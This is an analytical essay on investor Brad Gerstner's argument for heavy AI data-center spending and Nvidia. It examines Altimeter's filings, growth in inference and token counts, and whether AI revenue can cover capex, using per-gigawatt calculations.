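# Brad Gerstner's case for the AI compute buildout and Nvidia

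## Gerstner, Altimeter and the first bet on Nvidia

Brad Gerstner is an American technology investor and the founder and chief executive of Altimeter Capital, which buys shares in listed and private technology companies. Since 2023 he has argued publicly that the very large sums going into AI data centers are money well spent. He expects demand for AI computing power to keep growing, AI revenue to cover the cost of the data centers, and Nvidia, which sells most of the chips inside them, to keep much of the profit. Altimeter has held Nvidia shares since late 2022, though in November 2026 Gerstner said he had cut the position from large to small over the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Brad Gerstner trims NVIDIA and bets $5 billion on Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

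Gerstner came to investing late. According to an interviewer at the Hoover Institution, he had earned a law degree, served as Indiana's deputy secretary of state and completed a Harvard MBA. In a talk of 2 November 2023, which Gil published as *Altimeter's Brad Gerstner on Macro, Tech and Startups*, Gerstner said he helped start an online travel business in 1999, sold it to the media executive Barry Diller in 2001, started two more companies and learned the hedge-fund trade at PAR Capital in Boston. Altimeter opened on 1 November 2008, during the financial crisis, with less than $5 million.

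Altimeter was meant to own both start-ups and listed shares, because what it learned from one would help with the other. Gerstner's example was deciding whether to buy or sell Nvidia. By his account, the firm's assets peaked at over $21 billion in 2021, it returned $6 billion to investors, and in late 2023 it managed over $10 billion, split about equally between public and venture funds. Equibles' *Altimeter Capital Management, LP* gives a figure of $18.75 billion for 2026, up from $12.69 billion a year earlier, based on Form ADV, which investment advisers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

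Gerstner has made most of his argument aloud, on podcasts and television. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley host BG2, a podcast on technology and markets that comes out every two weeks. He is a frequent guest on CNBC's *Halftime Report*, and he has appeared on All-In, a podcast by a group of technology investors, where he spent much of 2021 warning that markets had lost touch with reality. Spoken remarks are less precise than a written forecast and often don't include a date by which they should come true. Several of his best-known remarks are in print only as someone else's summary.

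### The terms, and how the money moves

In the AI industry, compute means the processing power that trains and runs models, and people measure it in chips, dollars or gigawatts of power. Most of it comes from GPUs, the chips Nvidia is known for. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation the finished model does each time it answers a question or carries out a task. Models read and write text in tokens, units often shorter than a word, and sellers count and price AI use by the token.

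A frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, builds the most capable models. A hyperscaler, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, runs very large cloud data centers for all kinds of customers. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, is a newer company that rents out AI chips and often borrows heavily to buy them. Capex (capital expenditure) here means what these companies spend on data centers, chips and power equipment.

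A business that uses Anthropic's model Claude pays Anthropic for the tokens. Anthropic pays a cloud company for the data centers where Claude runs. The cloud company buys GPUs from Nvidia, and Nvidia pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Much of this spending happens in the opposite order, because the cloud company has to buy the chips before the customer can buy the tokens, so somebody is always spending in expectation of revenue that has not yet arrived.

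SpaceX, the rocket company, is a recent example of the middle link. On 12 June 2026, the day it went public, Gerstner said in *CNBC Halftime Report with Brad Gerstner* (2026) that its revenue from leasing data centers to Anthropic and Google had gone from nothing to $27 billion in six weeks. He also repeated a rumor that Elon Musk had asked for a fifth of the supply of Vera Rubin, a new generation of Nvidia's chips.

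### The entry in late 2022 and the "super cycle"

The record of Altimeter's share dealings comes from its 13Fs, the quarterly filings in which large US investment managers list their long positions in US-listed securities. HoldingsIntel's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP*, which compiles these filings, dates the Nvidia holding to the fourth quarter of 2022 and shows it in every quarter through mid-2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A 13F shows only what a firm held on the last day of the quarter, so Altimeter may have bought Nvidia before the release or in the month after it. We therefore can't tell from the filing whether the firm anticipated the boom or reacted quickly to its first sign.

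Gerstner explained his reasoning publicly later, in the November 2023 talk. He presented AI as the successor to the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing, each of which had given investors about a decade of growth. "Now we're entering another super cycle in AI," he told Gil, calling it "what we probably invest against for the next two decades". Gil had compared the tech economy to an oil economy that was running dry and then discovered shale, and Gerstner thought there was a good chance the comparison was right.

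In the same talk, Gerstner warned that an investor could be right about the size of the shift and still be "deadly wrong from an investing perspective". His example was internet search in 1998. Everyone could see that search would be huge, the young search companies all had fast-growing revenue, and every venture firm felt it had to own one. Almost all of those companies became worthless. He estimated that an investor who ignored the field until Google's listing in 2004 could still have captured 95 percent of the profits that search ever made. Looking at the AI labs in 2023, he said he was "haunted by the AltaVistas and AskJeeves of the world".

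Investing in a chip supplier is one way around that problem. Whichever lab became the Google of AI would need GPUs, and so would the losing labs until they ran out of money. This is probably the simplest reason for a believer in the super cycle to choose Nvidia over any particular lab. The weakness is that some of the supplier's revenue comes from the eventual losers and will end when they fail.

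By September 2024 Gerstner had a more specific argument. Insider Monkey's *Brad Gerstner Thinks Nvidia (NVDA) is the 'Most Important Company'* quotes him as saying on CNBC that month that "Nvidia is not just in the business of generative AI." He said the world would also have to replace "the trillion dollars of CPU-driven data centers", which are built around ordinary processors. If he is right, part of the demand for GPUs does not depend on whether chatbots ever make money. Gerstner credited the point to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had an obvious interest in customers believing it.

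Gerstner responded to the worry that AI spending might not earn a return by saying that Wall Street was chasing a "red herring about ROI" (return on investment), since in the boardrooms of the hyperscalers and big enterprises "they are all leaning into investing". He and Gurley discussed the question again on BG2 on 23 September 2024, in *Ep16. Nuclear Update, AI Fast & Furious, State of VC*. Gerstner said that with tens of billions of dollars at stake over three to five years, one has to assume that "sane people like Jensen and Oracle and Amazon" see something that justifies the spending.

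That argument relies on the buyers' confidence, and it has some force because these companies know their own order books and outsiders do not. But Gerstner's own story about search is a counterexample. The venture firms of 1998 were also well informed, and each had a reason to buy that seemed sound to it, but part of that reason was that all the others were buying. The confidence in boardrooms in 2024 was good evidence that Nvidia would sell many chips in 2025, but much weaker evidence that the chips would pay for themselves.

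### Small, medium and large

Altimeter makes a small number of large bets. Gerstner told Gil that the firm waits, studies, and then puts "more wood behind each swing of the bat". He said on CNBC in June 2026 that Altimeter put 20 percent of its fund into Facebook after the shares fell to about $17 following the company's 2012 listing.

Podcast Digest's *The ROI reckoning arrives* (2026) summarizes a CNBC interview of 28 May 2026 in which Gerstner described a "3/6/9" rule for how much exposure to take: 30 percent is small, 60 percent medium and 90 percent large. Under the rule, someone with no exposure should "put 30% to work, then wait for your moments". *Brad Gerstner on NVIDIA*, a page on an interview site, describes the same three numbers as position sizes that he uses to adjust exposure when markets turn euphoric or despondent.

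It is unclear from the two summaries what the percentages are measured against. They can hardly be shares of the fund, since no fund can hold two stocks at 60 percent each without borrowing. They are most likely shares of the maximum Altimeter would want to own, either of one stock or of stocks in general. If so, going from large to small in Nvidia means selling about two thirds of a nearly full position, though Gerstner may use "large" and "small" more loosely.

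A cut this large need not mean that Gerstner has changed his mind about a company. In the same May interview, he said that Altimeter takes profits when a stock shoots past its price target, and that he would have to sell something to buy SpaceX shares because the firm's capital is limited.

### Altimeter's stakes along the chain

By 2026 Altimeter held stakes in companies at nearly every stage of the supply chain between AI customers and chip factories. Agent402's *Altimeter Capital Management 13F holdings* lists the ten largest positions in Altimeter's most recent 13F, which covers 30 September 2026. Equibles has the full list for 30 June. *超级IPO，遭疯抢* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, names SpaceX and the memory maker Micron among the smaller holdings in the September filing. The evidence for the stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic is Gerstner's own statement on CNBC on 16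 November 2026 that "We're major shareholders in both," which Lange (2026) reported in *Brad Gerstner Says AI Is at Its 'Google 2005' Moment*.

| Company | Place in the chain | Altimeter's interest | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs GPUs | $2.29 billion, 30 September 2026 | Filing (Agent402) |
| Cerebras | Makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's | $1.01 billion, 30 September | Filing (Agent402) |
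| TSMC | Manufactures chips for Nvidia and others | $654 million, 30 September | Filing (Agent402) |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Hyperscalers | $611 million and $607 million, 30 September | Filing (Agent402) |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | $605 million, 30 June; outside the ten largest by 30 September | Filings (Equibles, Agent402) |
| Micron | Makes memory chips | $242 million, 30 June; still held in September | Filings (Equibles, 财联社) |
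| SpaceX | Leases data centers to labs | $304 million, 30 June; still held in September | Filings (Equibles, 财联社) and Gerstner |
| OpenAI | Frontier lab | "Major shareholders" | Gerstner (Lange) |
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | "Major shareholders", plus a $5 billion order in its stock market listing | Gerstner (Lange) |

Nvidia, Cerebras and TSMC made up about 40 percent of the listed shares that Altimeter reported in September. To a large extent, these holdings are a single bet on demand for AI compute. Gerstner made a similar point about SpaceX in June, saying "This valuation hangs on the fact that we have huge demand" for AI compute.

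Altimeter may have received much less Anthropic stock than the $5 billion it ordered. The order was more than five times the largest it had ever placed in a new listing, and equal to about half the value of all the listed shares in the September filing. Gerstner put demand for the offering at ten to twenty times the shares on sale, according to 财联社. If the banks had filled every order in the same proportion, Altimeter would have received between $250 million and $500 million. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The 13F for the end of December will be the first that can show how much Anthropic stock Altimeter holds.

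13F filings omit cash, most foreign shares and short positions, which are bets that a stock will fall. The missing short positions matter here because one of Altimeter's funds sells short, according to WhaleWisdom's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP*. The filings also go out of date quickly. In the second quarter of 2026 Altimeter bought shares in the chip designer Qualcomm and three makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and by the end of September it had sold all four stakes, as Beren (2026) reported in *Billionaire Brad Gerstner's Altimeter Opened a $680 Million Tesla Stake*. By then it had also bought a put, an option that gains value when prices fall, on $512 million worth of shares in a fund that tracks semiconductor companies. A 13F doesn't show what Altimeter paid for the put or when it expires, so nobody outside the firm can say how much of its chip exposure the put offsets.

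Gerstner's statements sometimes conflict with Altimeter's filings. According to the profile of him that accompanies *Ep16. Nuclear Update, AI Fast & Furious, State of VC*, he said in 2026 that he owned no Microsoft and that 80 percent of his capital had been in companies like Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. But Altimeter reported Microsoft shares at the end of both June and September, and the June list contains neither AMD nor Broadcom. He may have traded between the reporting dates or meant his personal money, or the profile may be wrong. The filings are the better guide to what Altimeter owned on the reporting dates.

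Gerstner is usually open about these interests, which inform his views but also limit what he can share. An investor in the labs hears things about demand that an outside analyst does not, and Altimeter was designed from the start to provide that advantage. On BG2 in September 2024, he confirmed that Altimeter was talking to OpenAI about its new funding round and added that there were "some things I can share and things I can't share". He then discussed how fast ChatGPT was growing. His listeners could not know which figures he would have chosen if he had been free to use them all.

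## Why demand for inference would keep growing

In the same BG2 episode of September 2024, Gerstner and Gurley discussed o1, a model that OpenAI had previewed that month. Earlier models started answering immediately, while o1 first works through a problem in many intermediate steps. Until then AI companies had improved their models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more data, so forecasts of chip demand depended largely on expected spending on training. With o1, a company could also get better answers by using more computation on each question. This gave Gerstner a reason to expect growth in chip demand that didn't depend on ever larger training runs.

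Reasoning makes each answer longer. In *Ep16. Nuclear Update, AI Fast & Furious, State of VC*, Gurley pointed out that OpenAI's graphs of o1's performance used a logarithmic axis, so each further step of improvement takes about ten times as much processing. Gerstner expected a model like o1 to use about 100 times as much inference as a model that answers in a single pass.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, multiply the amount of inference again. An agent may work for hours, use software tools and hand parts of the job to other agents, and every step requires more inference. The number of users is growing too. Huang said in a September 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), that OpenAI's customers were growing exponentially, and so was the computation behind each use. If ten times as many people each made ten times as many requests, and each request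 took 100 times as many tokens, the total would rise 10,000-fold. None of this requires a larger model, so demand for chips could keep growing even if training slowed.

The hosts raised some of the difficulties themselves. OpenAI had disclosed that the extra steps made o1's answers worse on some problems. Gerstner expected AI companies to send easy questions to simpler models, which would limit the multiplier. When Gerstner said "the world is inference-constrained", Gurley replied that this might be a financial problem too, because a new feature can cost far more to run than customers pay for it. If so, part of the shortage would disappear once the companies charged the full cost.

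### The billionfold prediction

Huang spoke to Gerstner and Clark Tang, a partner at Altimeter, on BG2 on 4 October 2024. According to Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang's latest 10,000-word interview* (2024), he imagined giving an AI a question, telling it to think all night and collecting its best answer in the morning. He said a model might run 10,000 internal inferences before it replied.

The best-known line from Gerstner's conversations with Huang is Huang's claim that inference was "about to go up by a billion times". It comes from a short exchange at the start of the transcript by The Singju Post, apparently a replay from 2024. Gerstner had just said that inference made up over 40 percent of Nvidia's revenue and was about to take off because of reasoning. He repeated Huang's figure as a million, and Huang corrected him to a billion. Neither man gave a starting point or a date in that exchange,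 or specified whether he meant tokens, computation or money. The number was probably meant for emphasis, since Gerstner could misstate it by a factor of a thousand without changing the point.

Gerstner nevertheless took it seriously. When Huang returned in September 2025, Gerstner called it perhaps the most profound thing from the earlier interview and asked whether Huang was still as confident. "I underestimate," Huang said. He was more confident than before because an AI product was now a system of several models running at once, some using tools and some doing research. He added that training now also involved a lot of inference, since a model practices a skill by trying many answers until it gets one right.

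In March 2026 Huang said that demand for inference had already grown a millionfold since 2023, according to notes by jazracherif (2026), in *GTC 2026 Keynote*. A hundredfold of that came from more use, which leaves 10,000-fold for the computation behind each use. Then in September 2026, at the annual All-In summit, Gerstner said that the billionfold prediction was coming true in the age of agents. 许, in *AI交易”还能继续吗？*, reports the three figures he gave: 47 quadrillion inference tokens expected in 2026, median business spending on AI up about 17-fold in 18 months, and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, up 40-fold in eight months. (A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.)

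A billionfold rise is less absurd than it sounds if growth is fast enough. It would take four and a half years at 100-fold a year, a figure Gerstner had cited a year before the summit.

### What the token counts measure

Google's monthly tokens had grown from about 9 trillion to 980 trillion, which Gerstner described on CNBC in late August 2025 as "a 100x increase in a year" (Saleem, 2025, *Brad Gerstner Explains Why NVIDIA (NVDA) Will Keep Growing*).

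Both numbers are Google's own counts. Its chief executive, Pichai (2026), later confirmed in *I/O 2026* that the lower one, 9.7 trillion, is for May 2024. Google announced the higher one in July 2025, in a statement that the venture capitalist Tunguz quotes in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* The hundredfold rise therefore took about fourteen months, a pace of roughly 50-fold a year. That is still extraordinary, but the count covers everything Google processes "across our surfaces", including Search, where the company began rolling out AI summaries to ordinary users in May 2024. Someone who types the same query as before now causes Google to process thousands of tokens without having asked for a summary.

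The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objects that such totals mostly reflect computing effort, not real usage or practical value. This is a good objection to treating the totals as evidence that people benefit from AI, but it matters less for estimating demand for chips, which have to process a token whether or not anyone wanted it. The more serious problem for Gerstner's case is that Google can add AI to Search only once. After that, growth has to come from people and businesses choosing to use AI more.

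Growth did slow. Tunguz, in *Is token consumption slowing down*, calculated that Google's monthly token total grew by about 250 trillion a month between May and July 2025, but by only 107 trillion a month from then until October. The slowdown was partly temporary. The total had passed 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026, so it grew by about 270 trillion a month over the seven months after October. But proportional growth still fell, from almost 50-fold in the year to May 2025 to about sevenfold in the year to May 2026.

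Use by paying customers is better evidence of demand than Google's total. Businesses and developers pay to use Google's Gemini models through an API, which connects their software to Google's. In May 2026 these customers used 19 billion tokens a minute, about a quarter of Google's total. Tunguz calculates in *Google earnings Q4 2025* that their use rose 52-fold in the year to December 2025, to 10 billion tokens a minute. I/O Fund's *AI token demand shattering forecasts* gives 22 billion for the second quarter of 2026, slightly more than double the figure six months earlier, or a rate of about fivefold a year. Like Google's total, paid use grew enormously for one year and then more slowly, though still very fast.

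Amazon's year of enormous growth may have come later. *Inference is Accelerating* (Vickery and Sarracino, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business processed more tokens between January and March 2026 than in all previous years combined. If growth was steady, the number of tokens at least doubled every quarter, or grew at least 16-fold a year, but one exceptional quarter could also explain the figure.

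Gerstner's figure of 47 quadrillion tokens is harder to interpret, because the published accounts of his talk don't say who counted them and disagree on what was counted. 许 refers to tokens that models will generate, while Wallstreetcn's *两年前所有人都笑老黄，现在AI“10亿倍增长”真的来了* refers to tokens consumed. The difference matters because a model usually takes in far more tokens than it generates, and Google's "processed" tokens appear to include both.

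The 47 quadrillion figure is very unlikely to be a world total if tokens are counted the way Google counts them. By that count, Google was processing tokens at a rate of 38 quadrillion a year in May 2026. If the rate had stayed there, Google alone would have processed about 35 quadrillion tokens in 2026. If it had kept growing as it did from October to May, the total would have been about 50 quadrillion. So the 47 quadrillion may be Google's own total, or a world total that leaves out most input tokens.

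If the number is comparable with Google's earlier ones, it implies much slower growth than in 2025. The 980 trillion a month that Gerstner cited in August 2025 is about 12 quadrillion a year, so 47 quadrillion would be a fourfold rise. Compared with Google's rate in May 2024, before the billionfold prediction, it would be a rise of about 400-fold. Reaching a billionfold would require a further increase of about 2.5 million times. The computation behind an average token may have changed too, but nothing suggests it changed enough to close that gap.

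The 40-fold figure for Codex users presumably comes from OpenAI, since only OpenAI can count them. It covers a single young product and measures users rather than tokens. The figure for median business spending also has no named source. It depends heavily on which businesses are in the sample and how little they spent at the start, and an increase from $100 to $1,700 a month would fit it.

### From tokens to chips

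Nvidia sells the chips that produce tokens, and the number of chips needed per token keeps falling. At the March 2026 keynote, Huang said that Nvidia's current systems produce a token at a thirty-fifth of what it cost on Hopper, the generation the company was selling in 2023. RCR Wireless' *Agents, inference and token economics* describes the comparison as one for small models. Where it holds, customers would have to use more than 35 times as many tokens before their spending on producing them rose.

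Customers are also trying to save money. In May 2026 Pichai said many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year. He recommended a cheaper Google model and calculated that the top companies, which use about a trillion tokens a day, could each save over $1 billion a year by moving 80 percent of their work to it. A company that took his advice would use as many tokens as before but probably need fewer chips.

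The counterargument is that cheaper tokens lead people to use many more of them. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. The paradox holds only where use grows by more than the price falls. Gerstner's 17-fold rise in business spending already accounts for lower prices because it is measured in money. If the sample is representative, businesses have responded to cheaper tokens by spending much more in total.

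How long they keep doing so depends on what the agents replace. Gerstner argued on All-In that agents are "competing with labor budgets", which are far larger than software budgets. According to StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, Chamath Palihapitiya, a regular host, said in the same episode that he could find no good example of a large company where AI had produced a lasting gain in profit margins beyond a small test. If he is right, some current spending is experimental, and companies could cut it quickly.

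An early test came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to o1 in ability that anyone could download. Attention turned to how little DeepSeek had spent on training. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value, as investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips. But R1 made tokens cheaper and, as a reasoning model, used more of them for each answer. Microsoft's figures for the following weeks, which Tunguz quotes, show no drop in demand. Its service for developers processed over 100 trillion tokens in the first quarter of 2025, five times as many as a year earlier, and half of them came in the last month. The investors who sold on 27 January were wrong about 2025 at least, though one quarter at one supplier can't show that DeepSeek's low prices caused the increase.

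Worry about open models, which anyone can download and run, returned in the summer of 2026. Gerstner said at the summit that it was one reason technology shares had stalled in June and July. Open models still need chips, so switching to one doesn't reduce a business's demand for compute unless the model is also smaller. But open models could hurt Nvidia indirectly, because Gerstner expects about half of the computing capacity built in 2027 to go to Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two labs lost enough customers to open models, they could no longer afford their share, and it is unclear who would rent it instead.

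The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run agents has grown faster, largely because newer chips are better at it. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026), Epoch estimates that this capacity, counting all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and it expects growth to slow.

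| Measure | Who counted | Growth per year | Years to a billionfold at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, all Google products, May 2024 to July 2025 | Google (Pichai, Tunguz) | about 50-fold | 5 |
| Tokens, all Google products, May 2025 to May 2026 | Google (Pichai) | about 7-fold | 11 |
| Tokens, paying users of Gemini's API, late 2025 to mid-2026 | Google (Tunguz, I/O Fund) | about 5-fold | 13 |
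| Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | Epoch AI | 4.6-fold | 14 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | Epoch AI | 2.5-fold | 23 |

Google runs much of its AI on chips it designs itself, so its token counts are only loosely connected to world chip sales. Still, the order of the rows is what we would expect if efficiency gains met much of the growth in tokens, leaving demand for chips to grow more slowly. Sales of computing power that multiply by 2.5 every year are an enormous business, but that growth is far below what talk of a billionfold, or even a hundredfold, increase would lead an investor to expect.

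Epoch's figures also make Huang's millionfold increase in inference hard to take literally. At those growth rates, the computing power sold each quarter rose about 50-fold between the start of 2023 and March 2026. For inference to have grown a millionfold, each unit of computing power would have to do thousands of times as much inference as before, even allowing for chips moved from training. Huang was more likely estimating how much computation people would now want at 2023 levels of efficiency.

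Inference also shows little sign yet of overtaking training as a reason to buy Nvidia's chips. Gerstner put inference at over 40 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Apoorv Agrawal, another Altimeter partner, later told a Stanford class that about 40 percent of the GPUs Nvidia sells go to inference and 60 percent to training, according to 赵's *知名PE合伙人斯坦福授课*. Agrawal expects inference's share to rise. The split is blurry because much of training now consists of inference. But if the two figures are roughly right, both uses grew at a similar rate, and nobody has yet seen whether inference alone could support chip demand if the labs cut back on training.

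For the next year or so, the supply of electricity may matter more than demand for inference. On BG2 in June 2026 (transcribed by The Transcript Desk as *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*), Gerstner estimated that 25 to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity would be added in 2026, while his guest Gavin Baker of Atreides Management estimated 20 to 25. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicts 43 gigawatts for 2027. Gerstner told the summit in September that this was too aggressive and that 25 was more realistic, because of slow permits, queues for grid connections, and shortages of equipment and skilled workers. By his estimates, the industry will add about as much capacity in 2027 as in 2026, regardless of demand for tokens. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's revenue is "almost correlated to power". If that remains true, Nvidia would have to earn more from each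 gigawatt to grow in 2027.

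## Whether AI revenue can pay for the data centers

In September 2024, Gurley suggested that inference was scarce partly because AI companies sold it below cost. If so, data center builders risk ordering too much, because they place orders during the shortage and the capacity arrives a year or more later. If prices have risen to cover costs by then, some of the demand will have gone and the shortage will turn into a glut. According to StationLM, Gurley has also warned about circular revenues and seller financing, in which a supplier funds the customers who buy its products. Gerstner's answer in 2024 relied on the buyers' good sense, and he didn't say how much revenue they would need.

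A year later, in a BG2 interview at the end of October 2025, Gerstner himself asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how a company with $13 billion in revenue could make commitments of more than $1 trillion. OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity while reportedly bringing in about $13 billion a year in revenue, according to Fortune (2025). Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion and offered to find Gerstner a buyer if he wanted to sell his OpenAI shares. He then said OpenAI was betting on steep growth, both in ChatGPT and in new businesses.

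Technology shares fell the following week, and some people partly blamed this exchange. But OpenAI's finance chief had also raised the idea of a government guarantee that week, so the effect of the interview is hard to isolate. Altman soon gave a fuller answer in writing. He said the commitments ran over about eight years and annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025. The commitments average about $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue, so Altman's case depended entirely on growth.

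### How the test changed in 2026

In February 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were planning about $660 billion of capex for the year. Huang called that spending sustainable on CNBC because "all of these companies' cash flows are going to start rising", as Tiger Newspress' *Nvidia Stocks Soar 8%* (2026) reports. Cash flows had not started rising by June, when Gerstner said on BG2 that free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was down about 80 percent from a few years earlier at the seven largest technology companies. Huang may still be right, because the spending comes before the revenue.

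In the same episode, Gerstner said Morgan Stanley had raised its forecast for 2027 capex from $950 billion to $1.1 trillion. He thought $1.5 trillion was more likely, since the forecast left out companies such as SpaceX and CoreWeave. He compared that spending with about $300 billion of revenue for all the AI labs in 2027 and asked his guests, in The Transcript Desk's version, "Does that math work for you?" The group decided it did, mainly because they thought $300 billion was too low. One of them expected well over $200 billion of inference revenue by the end of 2026, and Gerstner or a guest described a path to $400 or $500 billion in 2027 and over a trillion by 2029. The transcript's speaker labels are unreliable at this point, so these forecasts are best attributed to the group rather than to Gerstner alone.

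According to 许, Gerstner said at the All-In Summit in September that annualized revenue at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX totaled about $100 billion and had to reach at least $180 billion by the end of the year for the "AI trade" to hold together. After that, he said, it had to climb from $200 billion to $450 billion, $800 billion and nearly $1 trillion.

| Date | Speaker | Spending | Revenue needed or expected |
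|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gerstner, to Altman | Over $1 trillion committed by OpenAI | No threshold; OpenAI had about $13 billion a year |
| February 2026 | Huang | $660 billion in 2026 | No figure; cash flows would rise |
| June 2026 | Gerstner | $1.5 trillion in 2027 | About $300 billion in 2027 |
| September 2026 | Gerstner | Continued growth in capex | $180 billion annualized by December, later almost $1 trillion |

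The September version is by far the strictest in form, because it can be proved wrong on a known date, but its number is no higher than before. In June, the table's forecast was more than $200 billion by December.

It is still demanding, because going from $100 billion to $180 billion in three and a half months means adding about $23 billion of annualized revenue every month. Anthropic's best month in 许's account is March, at $11 billion, after $2 billion in January and $4 billion in February. These figures make sense as monthly additions to annualized revenue. The article calls them monthly revenue, but that can't be right, because they add up to $17 billion and Anthropic's revenue for the whole first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The $4 billion or $8 billion a month that Gerstner called the most important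 number in the market is probably also an addition to annualized revenue.

The $100 billion total probably doesn't double-count the rent that Anthropic pays SpaceX out of its revenue. Gerstner put Anthropic at about $65 billion, which leaves about $35 billion for SpaceX and OpenAI. SpaceX's $27 billion of leases plus even OpenAI's old figure of $13 billion would come to $40 billion.

### The latest figures

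*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capex at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Tony Kim of the asset manager BlackRock estimated at a Milken Institute conference in May that the 2026 total, including the neoclouds, is about $1 trillion (Milken Institute, 2026).

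Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, which fits Gerstner's figure. But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term compute. Its compute commitments have reached $895.4 billion, about 13 times its annualized revenue. That is a heavy load, though OpenAI's ratio was over 100 when Gerstner questioned Altman.

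Cloud companies' revenue is also growing. Google Cloud's more than doubled to $31 billion, according to Lange. Part of this revenue comes from AI labs paying for compute, so adding cloud revenue to lab revenue overstates what final customers pay. Anthropic alone owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute.

OpenAI is still private and publishes no quarterly accounts, so outsiders will be able to check Anthropic's and SpaceX's parts of the $180 billion before they can check OpenAI's.

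### One gigawatt

The equipment will earn money for several years, so comparing $1.5 trillion of capex with $300 billion of revenue in the same year overstates the problem. Looking at a single gigawatt of capacity makes it easier to see what has to happen for the investment to pay off.

In June Gavin Baker of Atreides Management said a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $60 billion to build. About $35 billion of that is for chips and $25 billion is for land, buildings, power and cooling, according to CEOInterviews.AI's transcript of the episode. Clark Tang of Altimeter said yearly revenue per gigawatt had risen from $20 billion in the best case at the start of 2026 to $30 billion, and in some cases to almost $40 billion.

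The calculations below assume that the gigawatt runs at full capacity, that prices stay the same and that nothing has resale value. In the first case, the owner writes off the whole $60 billion in equal parts over five years. The training cases use Tang's estimate that 35 percent of the spending goes to developing the next model and earns nothing yet. The short-life cases write off the chips over three years and everything else over five.

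| Case | Yearly write-off | Yearly revenue | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capacity earns, five-year life | $12 billion | $20–40 billion | $8–28 billion |
| 35 percent goes to training | $12 billion | $13–26 billion | $1–14 billion |
| Chips last three years | $16.7 billion | $20–40 billion | $3.3–23.3 billion |
| Both | $16.7 billion | $13–26 billion | –$3.7 billion to $9.3 billion |

The money left over still has to cover electricity, staff and interest. Electricity is fairly small, about $600 million a year at seven cents per kilowatt-hour. Interest is larger. A builder who borrowed the full $60 billion at 7 percent, the middle of the range Baker mentioned, would owe $4.2 billion in the first year. Every case makes money at $40 billion of revenue, but only the first clearly does at $20 billion.

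Some of these assumptions are too harsh. A building lasts much longer than five years. If the owner wrote off everything except the chips over fifteen years, the yearly cost in the first case would fall from $12 billion to $8.7 billion. If Tang's revenue figure is already an average over all of a lab's capacity, including the part that trains models, subtracting 35 percent for training counts it twice.

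The revenue figure is the weakest part of the example. Tang seems to use it both for what customers pay for tokens and for what a data center owner such as SpaceX charges a lab. By his numbers, SpaceX had leased capacity to Anthropic at $22–23 billion per gigawatt a year and to Google at $50 billion. A lab that pays $22 billion in rent and wants a 50 percent gross margin has to sell $44 billion of tokens from the same gigawatt. High rents benefit the data center's owner but raise the lab's costs, and Anthropic's third-quarter loss came from buying compute at short notice.

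Social Capital's *All-In's Liquidity '26*, notes from a June 2026 investor meeting, gives a much lower estimate, with a gigawatt costing about $50 billion and bringing in about $10 billion a year, apparently for OpenAI. If that cost is written off over five years, the revenue would cover only the write-off. In September, Gerstner thought another four to five gigawatts could in theory support $100 billion of additional revenue at Anthropic, or $20–25 billion per gigawatt. At that level, the bottom of Tang's range, whether revenue can pay for the data centers depends on how long the chips last and how much of the capacity earns revenue.

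### From one gigawatt to a trillion dollars

At Baker's price, the 25 gigawatts that Gerstner expects the industry to add in 2027 would cost $1.5 trillion. The yearly write-off on that one year of building would be $300 billion, equal to all the lab revenue Gerstner cited for 2027.

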